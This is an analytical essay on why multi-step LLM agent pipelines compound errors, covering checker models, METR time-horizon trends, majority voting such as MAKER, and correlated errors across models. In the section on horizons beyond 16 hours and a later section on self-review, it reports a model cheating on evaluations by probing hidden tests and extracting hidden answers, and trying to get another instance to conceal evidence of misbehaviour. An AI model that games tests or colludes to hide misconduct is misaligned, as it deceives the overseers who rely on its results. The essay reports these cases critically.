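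The equation behind the factor describes an estimate of the agent's competence. When old records lose their relevance, a cautious manager has less evidence that the agent is good, but the agent's outputs are no worse. If the estimate sinks towards a starting value of 0.5 instead of zero, the agent with a skill of 0.80 has a raw rate of 0.75 instead of 0.667, though its work is identical. Azevedo also applies the factor inconsistently. The part of the paper that uses information theory leaves it out, so the same agent and checker have an error rate of 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, and 94% of their output is correct instead of 90%.

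This choice can reverse the verdict on a pipeline:

| Step | Delivered quality with the evidence factor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 92.6% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 92.1% |

The factor puts a 90% target out of reach from the second step on, although the chain would otherwise meet it at any length. A forecast of delivered quality should leave the factor out. If a shifting environment does make agents worse, the designer should lower the skill figure directly.

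### Whether checkers can repair inherited errors

Quality levels off in the recursion because every checker repairs the same share of all the errors it receives, including those from earlier steps. If checkers can repair only the errors made at their own step, quality keeps falling with depth and the multiplication rule applies instead. For agents with a skill of 0.55, checkers with a catch rate of 0.65 and a required quality of 50%, *Delegation Capacity* uses the multiplication rule to estimate a maximum useful depth of three or four steps, which it calls conservative. Under the recursion, the same chain's quality stays at or above 77% at any depth.

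Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model checking in a third way. Their checker inspects the input to a step, so it can stop an inherited error but not a new one. If g is the chance of a new error and ρ the catch rate for inherited ones, the share of wrong outputs settles at

g / (g + ρ − gρ)

With no checking, the share approaches 100% as the chain grows. With perfect checking, it settles at g, because nobody inspects the latest step's own mistakes. Their simulations, like Azevedo's, confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about real agents.

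Applied to the ten-step pipeline, with 97% success at each step and no evidence factor, the three assumptions lead to very different requirements for a 95% target:

| What the checker at each step can repair | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|
| New and inherited errors | 36% |
| Inherited errors only | 59% |
| New errors only | 83% |

Available experiments suggest that inherited errors are often hard to repair. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline in which one agent extracted figures from company filings, a second calculated changes, a third wrote a report and a fourth reviewed it. They altered 346 figures after extraction and placed a number-matching program at each of the three handovers. The program flagged 75.4% of the altered figures at the first handover, 51.7% at the second and 10.7% at the third. By the end, a false cost figure might survive only as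 a percentage increase or a remark about difficult market conditions.

The catch rate falls along the chain, which already contradicts the recursion, and overlap between the checks makes the problem worse. At least one of the three checks flagged 76.9% of the altered figures, only 1.5 points more than the first check alone. The later two caught about 6% of the errors that the first had missed, whereas with a constant, independent catch rate of 75% they would have caught about 94%. All three checks ran the same program and so shared its blind spots. Different kinds of checker might overlap less. In about a third of the cases where an error was caught, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without putting in the right one.

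Checkers can also be more effective when they are given the original problem. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-stage pipeline on 120 arithmetic word problems, with an error planted in the first stage. Each later stage received only the previous stage's output. With Qwen3-14B, the pipeline solved about 21% of the problems. Adding an inspector without access to the original problem changed none of the results, but an inspector with access raised the success rate to about 82%. Across the four models tested, access to the problem raised the success rate by 36 to 61 percentage points. The effect may differ in size elsewhere, because all four were fairly small open-weight models running without extended reasoning, and common agent frameworks pass on more context than this pipeline did.

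Bu and colleagues also ran the inspector, without access to the problem, on pipelines with no planted error. It lowered accuracy on two models, by 19 and 13 points. Azevedo's formula has no term for a checker that spoils correct work, yet a little of this damage can outweigh a good catch rate. Under the recursion, a checker that repairs half of all errors would bring the ten-step pipeline to 97%. If the same checker also spoiled 2% of correct outputs at each step, the pipeline would reach only 94% and miss its target.

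### Coding across many tasks

Azevedo also proves a capacity theorem, which borrows from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It treats an agent as a noisy channel that carries a yes-or-no answer and flips it with some probability ε. Such a channel has a capacity of 1 − H_b(ε) bits per task, where H_b(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. If a checker reviews a share B of the tasks, the capacity is

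C_del(B) = (1 − B)[1 − H_b(ε₀)] + B[1 − H_b(ε₁)]

where ε₀ is the error rate without review and ε₁ the rate with it. For the agent with a skill of 0.80 and a checker with a catch rate of 0.70, capacity rises from 0.28 bits per task with no review to 0.67 with full review. The theorem states that whenever the tasks contain less information than this, some scheme exists that makes the chance of any error in a long block of tasks as small as one likes.

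That scheme depends on coding, in which the sender spreads each message over many symbols with some redundancy, so the receiver can reconstruct a damaged part from the rest. Ordinary agent pipelines have no such redundancy, so the promise of vanishing error doesn't apply to them. If an agent writes a faulty discount box, nobody can recover the right program from the next nine features in the queue.

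The theorem's statement about chains is also partly wrong. Azevedo writes that a chain of these channels has the same capacity as its weakest channel when coding takes place only at the two ends. But two channels that each flip 10% of answers have a capacity of 0.53 bits each and only 0.32 bits in sequence, because the errors accumulate. *Coding Schemes for Line Networks* explains that a line of unreliable links can reach the weakest link's capacity only if the nodes in between process the information. If those nodes have limited memory, the capacity is usually lower, according to *On Achievable Rates of Line Networks with Generalized Batched Network Coding* (2021). *Bits Through Deterministic Relay Cascades with Half-Duplex Constraint* (2009) reports that with no processing in between, the capacity of an endless chain falls to the rate that a single link can carry without any errors. That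 rate is zero for a channel that sometimes flips answers.

A chain of agents can do no better than its weakest member if each agent sees only what the previous one sent. This limit doesn't necessarily hold when agents can go back to the original request, as the more successful inspector did in the experiment by Bu and colleagues.

### How far the evidence goes

Azevedo's simulations match the formulas closely. Over 28 combinations of chain length and catch rate, the recursion came within 0.002 of the simulated quality, and autonomy time fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to drift. But the simulator uses the same assumptions as the formulas, so the close match mainly shows that the mathematics and the program agree.

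The only other test is the reconstructed software workflow, where the reviewer's step had a raw success rate of 62% and a delivered quality of 90%. Azevedo calculates the ceiling, buffer and autonomy time from estimates like these, but does not report whether quality actually fell below 75% after 5.3 time units.

Azevedo explicitly assumes that each output is either right or wrong, steps fail independently given their inputs, catch rates stay fixed, and agents do not adapt to their checkers. He also acknowledges that the main experiments do not compare the method with strong alternatives, such as established heuristics for software testing. He does not call any of these limitations minor.

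### Comparing the target with the ceiling

The idea of a ceiling does not depend on these formulas. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) derives one for a coordinator that plans from the reports of specialist agents. It splits the coordinator's failure rate into the lowest rate achievable with the information in the reports and the excess from using that information badly, and more reasoning can reduce only the second part.

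In one of their problems, two service providers must share an appointment slot, and each specialist's report narrows down when its provider is free. Suppose the reports leave ten equally likely slots, exactly one of which suits both. A coordinator that can check q slots in the original records before answering is right with probability at most (q + 1)/10. This limit is 10% with no checks, when the coordinator can only guess, and 50% with four. A more careful coordinator would not help, because the specialists have made no mistakes for it to catch. To raise the limit, the designer has to change what the specialists report or let the coordinator read more of the records.

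A designer can estimate a pipeline's ceiling without the recursion by running the pipeline on a sample of real work, applying every available check to every output, and measuring the share of final results that are correct. If that share is clearly below p_min, dividing the work differently between agents and reviewers will not raise it enough, and the designer should not extend the agents' autonomy. The sample has to be large enough to support that conclusion. A pipeline that meets a 95% requirement could easily score 93% in 200 runs by chance, but would very rarely do so in 1,000.

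The unchecked ten-step pipeline is 73.7% reliable, far below its target. Azevedo's remedies are more capable agents, smaller subtasks, better correction and a different topology. More capable agents require the least redesign, since they raise the 97% reliability of each step.

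## What stronger models change

For all ten steps to be right in 95% of runs, a stronger model must get each step right 99.49% of the time (0.95^(1/10)). The error rate per step must therefore fall from 3% to 0.51%, or about sixfold.

In general, a pipeline of n steps with required quality p_min can afford an error rate per step of

1 − p_min^(1/n) ≈ (1 − p_min) / n

Doubling the number of steps halves the allowable error rate per step. Raising the pipeline's required reliability from 95% to 99% cuts that rate by another factor of five.

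| Steps | Error allowed per step for 95% | Reduction from 3% | Error allowed per step for 99% | Reduction from 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.02% | 3 times | 0.20% | 15 times |
| 10 | 0.51% | 6 times | 0.10% | 30 times |
| 20 | 0.26% | 12 times | 0.050% | 60 times |
| 50 | 0.10% | 29 times | 0.020% | 149 times |
| 100 | 0.051% | 59 times | 0.010% | 299 times |

A developer who has found such a model may have trouble confirming it. To be 95% sure that a step fails less than 0.51% of the time, they need about 585 trials in a row without a failure, on inputs like those the pipeline will receive.

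### The case for waiting

The strongest argument for waiting is how fast time horizons have grown. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, gives new estimates for 14 models on 228 tasks, up from 170. The 50% horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days among models released since 2023.

The newest estimates come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

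The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. When METR changed its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, with no change to the model. ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

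Ord's half-life model assumes a constant hazard rate, so cutting errors sixfold makes the horizon six times as long. The horizon must double about 2.6 times to grow that much, which takes about 11 months at 131 days per doubling, or nine months at the newer rate. A company that would need most of a year to redesign its pipeline might do as well to wait for stronger models.

Some very long jobs have already succeeded. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days. An even chance of getting that many lines right with no repairs would require an error rate of about one in 770,000 lines. The port much more likely went well because people or agents found and fixed mistakes. Ports suit that way of working because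 the old program shows what the new one should do. The Bun port is good evidence that a strong model can sustain a long job under those conditions, but it doesn't show much about how often the model is right at the first attempt.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

With METR's own curve in place of the constant hazard, the wait is longer. METR fits the following curve to each model's results:

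P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6, from which the other horizons follow:

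| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds |

Because the curve is so flat, a longer 50% horizon improves reliability slowly. The ten-step pipeline's odds of success have to rise from 2.8:1 to 19:1. If β stays at 0.6, that requires a 50% horizon 25 times as long, rather than six times. At 131 days per doubling, the 4.6 doublings needed would take about 20 months.

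Nobody has measured the 19-second horizon. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and the choice of method. Broken tasks are common enough to matter. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

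The choice of curve matters just as much. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. METR's curve gives such failures almost no probability, so fitting them flattens the whole curve. To show the effect, METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 99% horizon on the refitted curve would be around four minutes instead of 19 seconds.

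Slips on easy tasks may ultimately limit a pipeline's reliability. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5% however short the task, a figure loosely based on research showing that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, a ten-step pipeline succeeds 95.1% of the time, which only just meets the user's requirement. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90.4% of the time. METR did not choose the cap with much care, and agents may slip more or less often than people. Still, to meet the user's requirement, each of the ten steps must fail about as rarely as people fail at trivial tasks.

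METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow much as the 50% and 80% horizons have. If so, waiting for stronger models will eventually work for this pipeline, but the date is hard to forecast, partly because doubling the horizon does not always take the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

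### Horizons beyond 16 hours

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. If a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, there is little data on where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve and on a few tasks. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from five machine-learning research tasks.

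The length estimates for the long tasks are also doubtful. By METR's analysis, 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, which pushes up the measured horizons of the strongest models.

Cheating adds a larger uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent framework. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most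 informative long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

In a pipeline, the same behaviour means that a step can pass its check and still be wrong. If the generator in the web shop's pipeline wrote code that passed the tests but didn't make the discount box work, its recorded success rate would rise without any benefit to customers.

The November update added much longer tasks, which should make long horizons easier to estimate, but Kinniment and colleagues say in their full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

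### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark. Much office work has neither. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, the models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

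In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If real work improved as fast as METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of nearly two years, but Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. The exact ratios should be treated with some caution because they compare predicted horizons with observed ones, and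 the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Even so, a developer whose steps involve messy work or judgement should not plan on METR's doubling time.

### Accuracy and reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, who found that reliability had improved less than accuracy, used twelve metrics in four groups:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and consume similar resources |
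| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, changes in data format and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is when it does |

The researchers ran each task five times as normal, reworded every instruction in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. The composite score averages the first three dimensions. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

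The researchers designed these metrics to be independent of accuracy, so stronger models can make fewer errors even when the composite score stays nearly flat. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the composite ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The ten-step pipeline benefits from higher accuracy whether or not the composite changes, but the remaining errors are still hard to anticipate.

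The highest outcome consistency score is 0.87, for an agent with 79.0% accuracy. Over five runs, a task with mixed results scores either 0.36 or 0.04, depending on how the runs split, so an average of 0.87 means roughly 14% to 20% of tasks had mixed results. That range is also the gap between the share of tasks the agent solved at least once and the share it solved every time. The lowest score, 0.55, implies that 47% to 70% of tasks had mixed results.

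Reworded instructions are a particular problem for pipelines because one agent often writes the instructions for the next. The three agents with the highest composite scores kept only 84% to 90% of their accuracy after rewording.

The agents' confidence is little help in finding failed runs. Given a random successful run and a random failed one, the most accurate agent on the leaderboard was more confident about the successful run only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best agent on this measure reached 75%. Developers therefore can't have a person check only the runs an agent is unsure about and trust the rest.

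The final version of the Princeton study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all clearly more accurate than earlier models. The study found small gains in reliability on customer service tasks, but on general-assistant tasks GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The 15 models tested don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pattern may have changed since mid-2026.

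The update also corrected two faults. The earlier formula gave a consistency score of zero to every task with mixed results, which made agents look more erratic than they were. Agents could find the answers to some general-assistant tasks, often by going straight to a website that hosted them.

### The cost of a correct result

Stronger models usually cost more per run, so the comparison should be based on cost per correct result. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability P, and someone detects every failure for free and starts again, a correct result costs c / P on average. The ten-step pipeline needs an average of 1.36 runs per correct result at a 73.7% success rate and 1.05 at 95%, so under these assumptions the stronger model is worth at most 29% more per run.

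Undetected failures change the calculation. If each bad run also causes a loss L, the cost per correct result is

(c + (1 − P) × L) / P

If a run costs 2 euros and each failed run loses another 40 (both figures invented), the weaker pipeline costs about 17 euros per correct result. The stronger one could cost up to 14 euros per run, seven times as much, and still be no more expensive per correct result. Several small models voting on each step might achieve the same error rate for less, so a developer should price that option too.

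The first formula assumes that failures happen by chance. On tasks that a model always fails, retries only add cost. Costs also vary from run to run. The leaderboard's resource consistency scores of 0.68 to 0.81 correspond to a typical variation of 21% to 39% around the average. Rabanser and colleagues found that costs became less predictable on harder tasks, so a budget based on a few easy runs is likely to be too low.

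### What a stronger model cannot supply

Some errors don't depend on how capable the model is. Suppose the web shop's manager asks for a discount box but doesn't say whether codes apply to goods already on sale, and the answer isn't in the shop's files. Even a perfect model has to guess. If 4% of requests have a gap like this and half of the guesses are wrong, 2% of runs are wrong with any model. To reach 95% overall, the error rate per step then has to fall to 0.31%, nearly a tenfold reduction instead of a sixfold one. If 10% of requests have such a gap, the pipeline can reach 95% only by making no other mistakes.

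A stronger model may be better at noticing the gap and asking about it, but this helps only if the agent has a person to ask.

Wrong instructions can do more damage than missing ones, because nothing prompts the agent to ask. If the manager writes that codes expire at midnight but means the end of the next working day, a better generator will implement the wrong rule more faithfully. The reviewer and the requirements check will both approve the implementation because it matches what the manager wrote, and customers' codes will expire too early.

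A model also can't check its own work independently. A second copy has the same training and is likely to misread the same requirement in the same way. It may not be a neutral reviewer either. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR during the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If the web shop used one stronger model as both generator and reviewer, it would probably ship fewer faults, but those that remained would tend to be ones neither copy can detect.

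## Splitting the task into smaller steps

To meet the user's requirement, the designer of the ten-step pipeline has to cut the errors per step to about a sixth of their current level. The designer can do this by running the current model several times on each step and comparing the answers, instead of buying a stronger model. Comparing answers is easiest when the steps are small, which is the main reason to split a task finely. Splitting the task without repeating each step helps much less.

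### Splitting without repetition

Suppose the designer cuts each of the ten steps in half. If errors fall evenly across a step, each half is right about 98.5% of the time, and all 20 halves succeed in 73.7% of runs, the same as the ten whole steps. But the pipeline now has ten more handovers. If each new handover garbles something in 0.5% of runs, the success rate drops to 70.1%.

Shorter pieces may make up for this by being easier for the agent, as they were in Zhao's arithmetic experiment.

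There is also an argument that splitting does harm. If the hazard rate declines during a task, an agent is most likely to fail near the start, and a designer who gives every piece to a fresh agent repeats the risky opening each time. On a Weibull curve with shape κ, cutting a task into n equal pieces changes its success rate from S to

S^(n^(1−κ))

For a task that one agent completes half the time, ten pieces given to ten fresh agents have these chances of all succeeding:

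| Hazard within the task | One agent, whole task | Ten fresh agents, one piece each |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (κ = 0.6) | 50% | 18% |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Rising (κ = 1.5) | 50% | 80% |

The argument applies if the hazard really decreases during a single task, for example because the agent learns useful information, and if the next agent doesn't receive that information. Zhao's results cast doubt on the first condition, and good notes can weaken the second by passing on what the agent learned. The argument also assumes that each piece gets only one attempt.

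### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann studied a similar problem in early computers, whose components sometimes failed. In a 1956 paper, he proposed running three copies of each operation and feeding the results to a component that outputs the majority result, so that the output is still correct if one copy fails. He allowed for failures in the majority component too, and showed that with enough copies a machine can be as reliable as its designer wants, provided that its parts fail independently and not too often.

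The same method works on the ten-step pipeline. If three samples of a step are each right 97% of the time and err independently, at least two of them are right 99.74% of the time. Ten such steps succeed in 97.4% of runs, which is above the target. Repetition adds redundancy that ordinary pipelines lack, but it requires three times as many calls.

### How MAKER works

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea to an extreme with a system called MAKER, in which each call to the model carries out only one step. The call receives the instructions and the current state of the work, and it returns an action and the new state, which a program passes to the next call. No call includes the reasoning behind earlier steps.

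For every step, MAKER collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. An easy step takes k votes, while a contested one takes more.

MAKER discards answers that are too long or badly formatted before they can count as votes, which its developers call red-flagging. Developers often write code to repair malformed answers, but Meyerson and colleagues found that bad formatting tended to go with bad reasoning. They also found that once an answer passed about 700 tokens, its error rate rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten.

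Suppose each sample is right with probability p and, as a worst case, all the wrong samples give the same wrong answer. The vote then picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped sequence. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the odds that voting gives the right answer are the odds for a single sample raised to the power k. At p = 0.97, the odds are about 32 to 1 for a single sample, 1,045 to 1 with k = 2, and 34,000 to 1 with k = 3.

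If each sample is correct 97% of the time, each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about 32. The allowable error rate per step is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so the required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of that number. For a 95% chance of completing the whole task without error, k = 2 is enough for up to 53 steps, and k = 3 for up to about 1,700.

Cost behaves very differently if one call has to do several steps. A call that does m steps produces a right vote only if all m are right, so the chance of one shrinks exponentially with m. The expected cost of the whole task is roughly

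c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

where s is the number of steps in the task and c is the cost of generating one step. At 97% per step and a fixed k, putting ten steps in each call raises the cost by about a third. A hundred steps per call raise it 20 times, and a thousand raise it about 16 trillion times. One step per call is thus essential for a very long task but not for a ten-step pipeline, whose designer could vote on complete runs for about a third more, as long as a program can compare the results.

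### Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier researchers had found that leading models working alone could manage five or six disks before their success rate fell to zero.

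If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, the formula gives these chances of completing the puzzle without an error:

| Votes | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|
| One sample per move | Less than 1 in 10^455 |
| k = 2 | 35% |
| k = 3 | 99.9% |

The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, because their cost formula showed it would be much cheaper than the other proprietary models they considered. They set k to 3 and discarded answers longer than 750 tokens. MAKER solved the puzzle with no errors after more than three million calls.

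Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers that the paper reproduces, the model read one peg from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was actually disk 2, and so moved disk 13 onto that peg. Luck may have helped the right answer win, because two of the wrong samples chose the same illegal move but wrote down the resulting peg differently, so their votes didn't count together.

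The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every prompt included a complete strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The only history it needed was the position of the disks and the previous move. Each step had one right answer, so a program could compare answers exactly. A few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle without any model. The paper acknowledges this and treats the puzzle purely as a test of reliable execution. A company with a task this well specified should usually write a program to do it instead.

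### Voting in the ten-step pipeline

If the samples err independently, then with k = 2 each step of the ten-step pipeline is right 99.90% of the time and the whole run is right 99.0% of the time. Voting takes an average of 2.1 calls per step. At the invented prices used earlier, the cost per correct result falls from about 17 euros to less than 5.

Voting also removes much of the objection to using fresh agents. In the falling-hazard case, each of the ten pieces succeeds 84% of the time. Voting with k = 3 would make all ten succeed 93% of the time, compared with 50% for one agent doing the whole task once. This again requires independent samples.

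The weak point of voting is its assumption that samples err independently. Suppose that on one input in a hundred, every sample of a step gives the same wrong answer, and only the other two percentage points of error vary from sample to sample. More votes can't then raise a step's accuracy above 99%, or the pipeline's above 90.4%. With k = 2, the pipeline reaches 90.1%. To meet the 95% requirement, shared errors can account for at most 0.51 of the three percentage points, or about one error in six.

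In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call the general form of this limit the modal ceiling. With more samples, a vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, so accuracy levels off at the share of inputs for which that answer is right.

A designer can estimate the shared part of the error by running each step twice on the same inputs. If errors are independent, both runs are wrong on 0.09% of inputs. If one percentage point of the error is shared, both are wrong on 1.04%. In a test with 2,000 inputs, both runs would be wrong on about two inputs in the first case and about 21 in the second.

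Meyerson and colleagues ran a test like this on 10,000 random moves and found none that the model got wrong both times. This is only limited evidence that errors are independent, because at around one error in a thousand each run would contain only about ten errors, and the test could easily miss a small overlap. In the full experiment, when they allowed long answers and repaired malformed ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two that independence predicts. Red-flagging removed many of these double errors, a much bigger benefit than its small effect on the average error rate.

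### Errors that samples of one model share

On questions harder than moving a disk, samples from one model often give the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 the same mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, with reasoning mode on and off. Two wrong answers to the same question matched 10% to 65% of the time with reasoning off and 19% to 77% of the time with it on, depending on the model and the set of questions. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons.

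Reasoning can still be a good choice, because it also cut the share of questions that most samples got wrong from 37% to 14%. But the remaining errors are harder to correct by majority vote.

Much of the agreement among wrong votes arises because a question has a tempting wrong answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared real votes with a simulation in which samples were independent but each question had fixed favourite wrong answers. The simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement among wrong votes in five open-weight models. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. GPT-4.1's answers were sampled using a different procedure, so the gap between it and the other models may not be due to the models themselves.

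More votes can then lower accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote over many samples will almost always pick the wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared 64 votes with a single sample on hard science questions and, according to Althoubi's summary, found that voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one small model and 66% for another. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a test of how well models check mathematical solutions, voting cut one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores from 76% to 32%.

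Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each sample so that errors overlap less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried a similar approach on competition mathematics, giving different samples different strategies, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. No prompt change moved the score by more than about two points, while switching to a larger model raised it by eight.

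That paper also calculates that if errors have a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. The formula is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation. Bay and Yearick derive the same formula but apply it only to measuring a model's accuracy. That seems right, because the success of voting depends on how often the model's most common answer is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time on hard inputs and 99% of the time on easy ones has correlated samples, yet with enough votes it would get every input right.

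### Errors that different models share

If one model's samples share too many errors, the designer can mix models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

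*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

These correlations can cancel out the benefit of a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

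The results for software are more hopeful. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote 48 working versions of the same program. Versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent, but a majority vote among versions still reduced failures significantly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which three-version voting cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites one in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if the models failed independently.

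The source of the errors probably explains much of the difference between these results. Many of the joint failures among the 48 programs came from a few weak points in the specification, where any model would have had to guess. Mistakes in following clear instructions may overlap less. In a puzzle experiment in *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), different models failed on largely different steps. A designer can check which case applies by counting how often two models fail on the same inputs. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) recommends this count as a diagnostic, after finding that common diversity scores don't clearly separate useful differences from differences in ability.

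### Voting on less regular tasks

Meyerson and colleagues have extended MAKER to tasks where nobody supplies the steps. For multiplication, some agents propose ways to split the problem, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until each part is simple enough to solve. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This shows that agents can vote on both how to split a task and what the answers are, though only for multiplication, which has exact answers and which a calculator does better.

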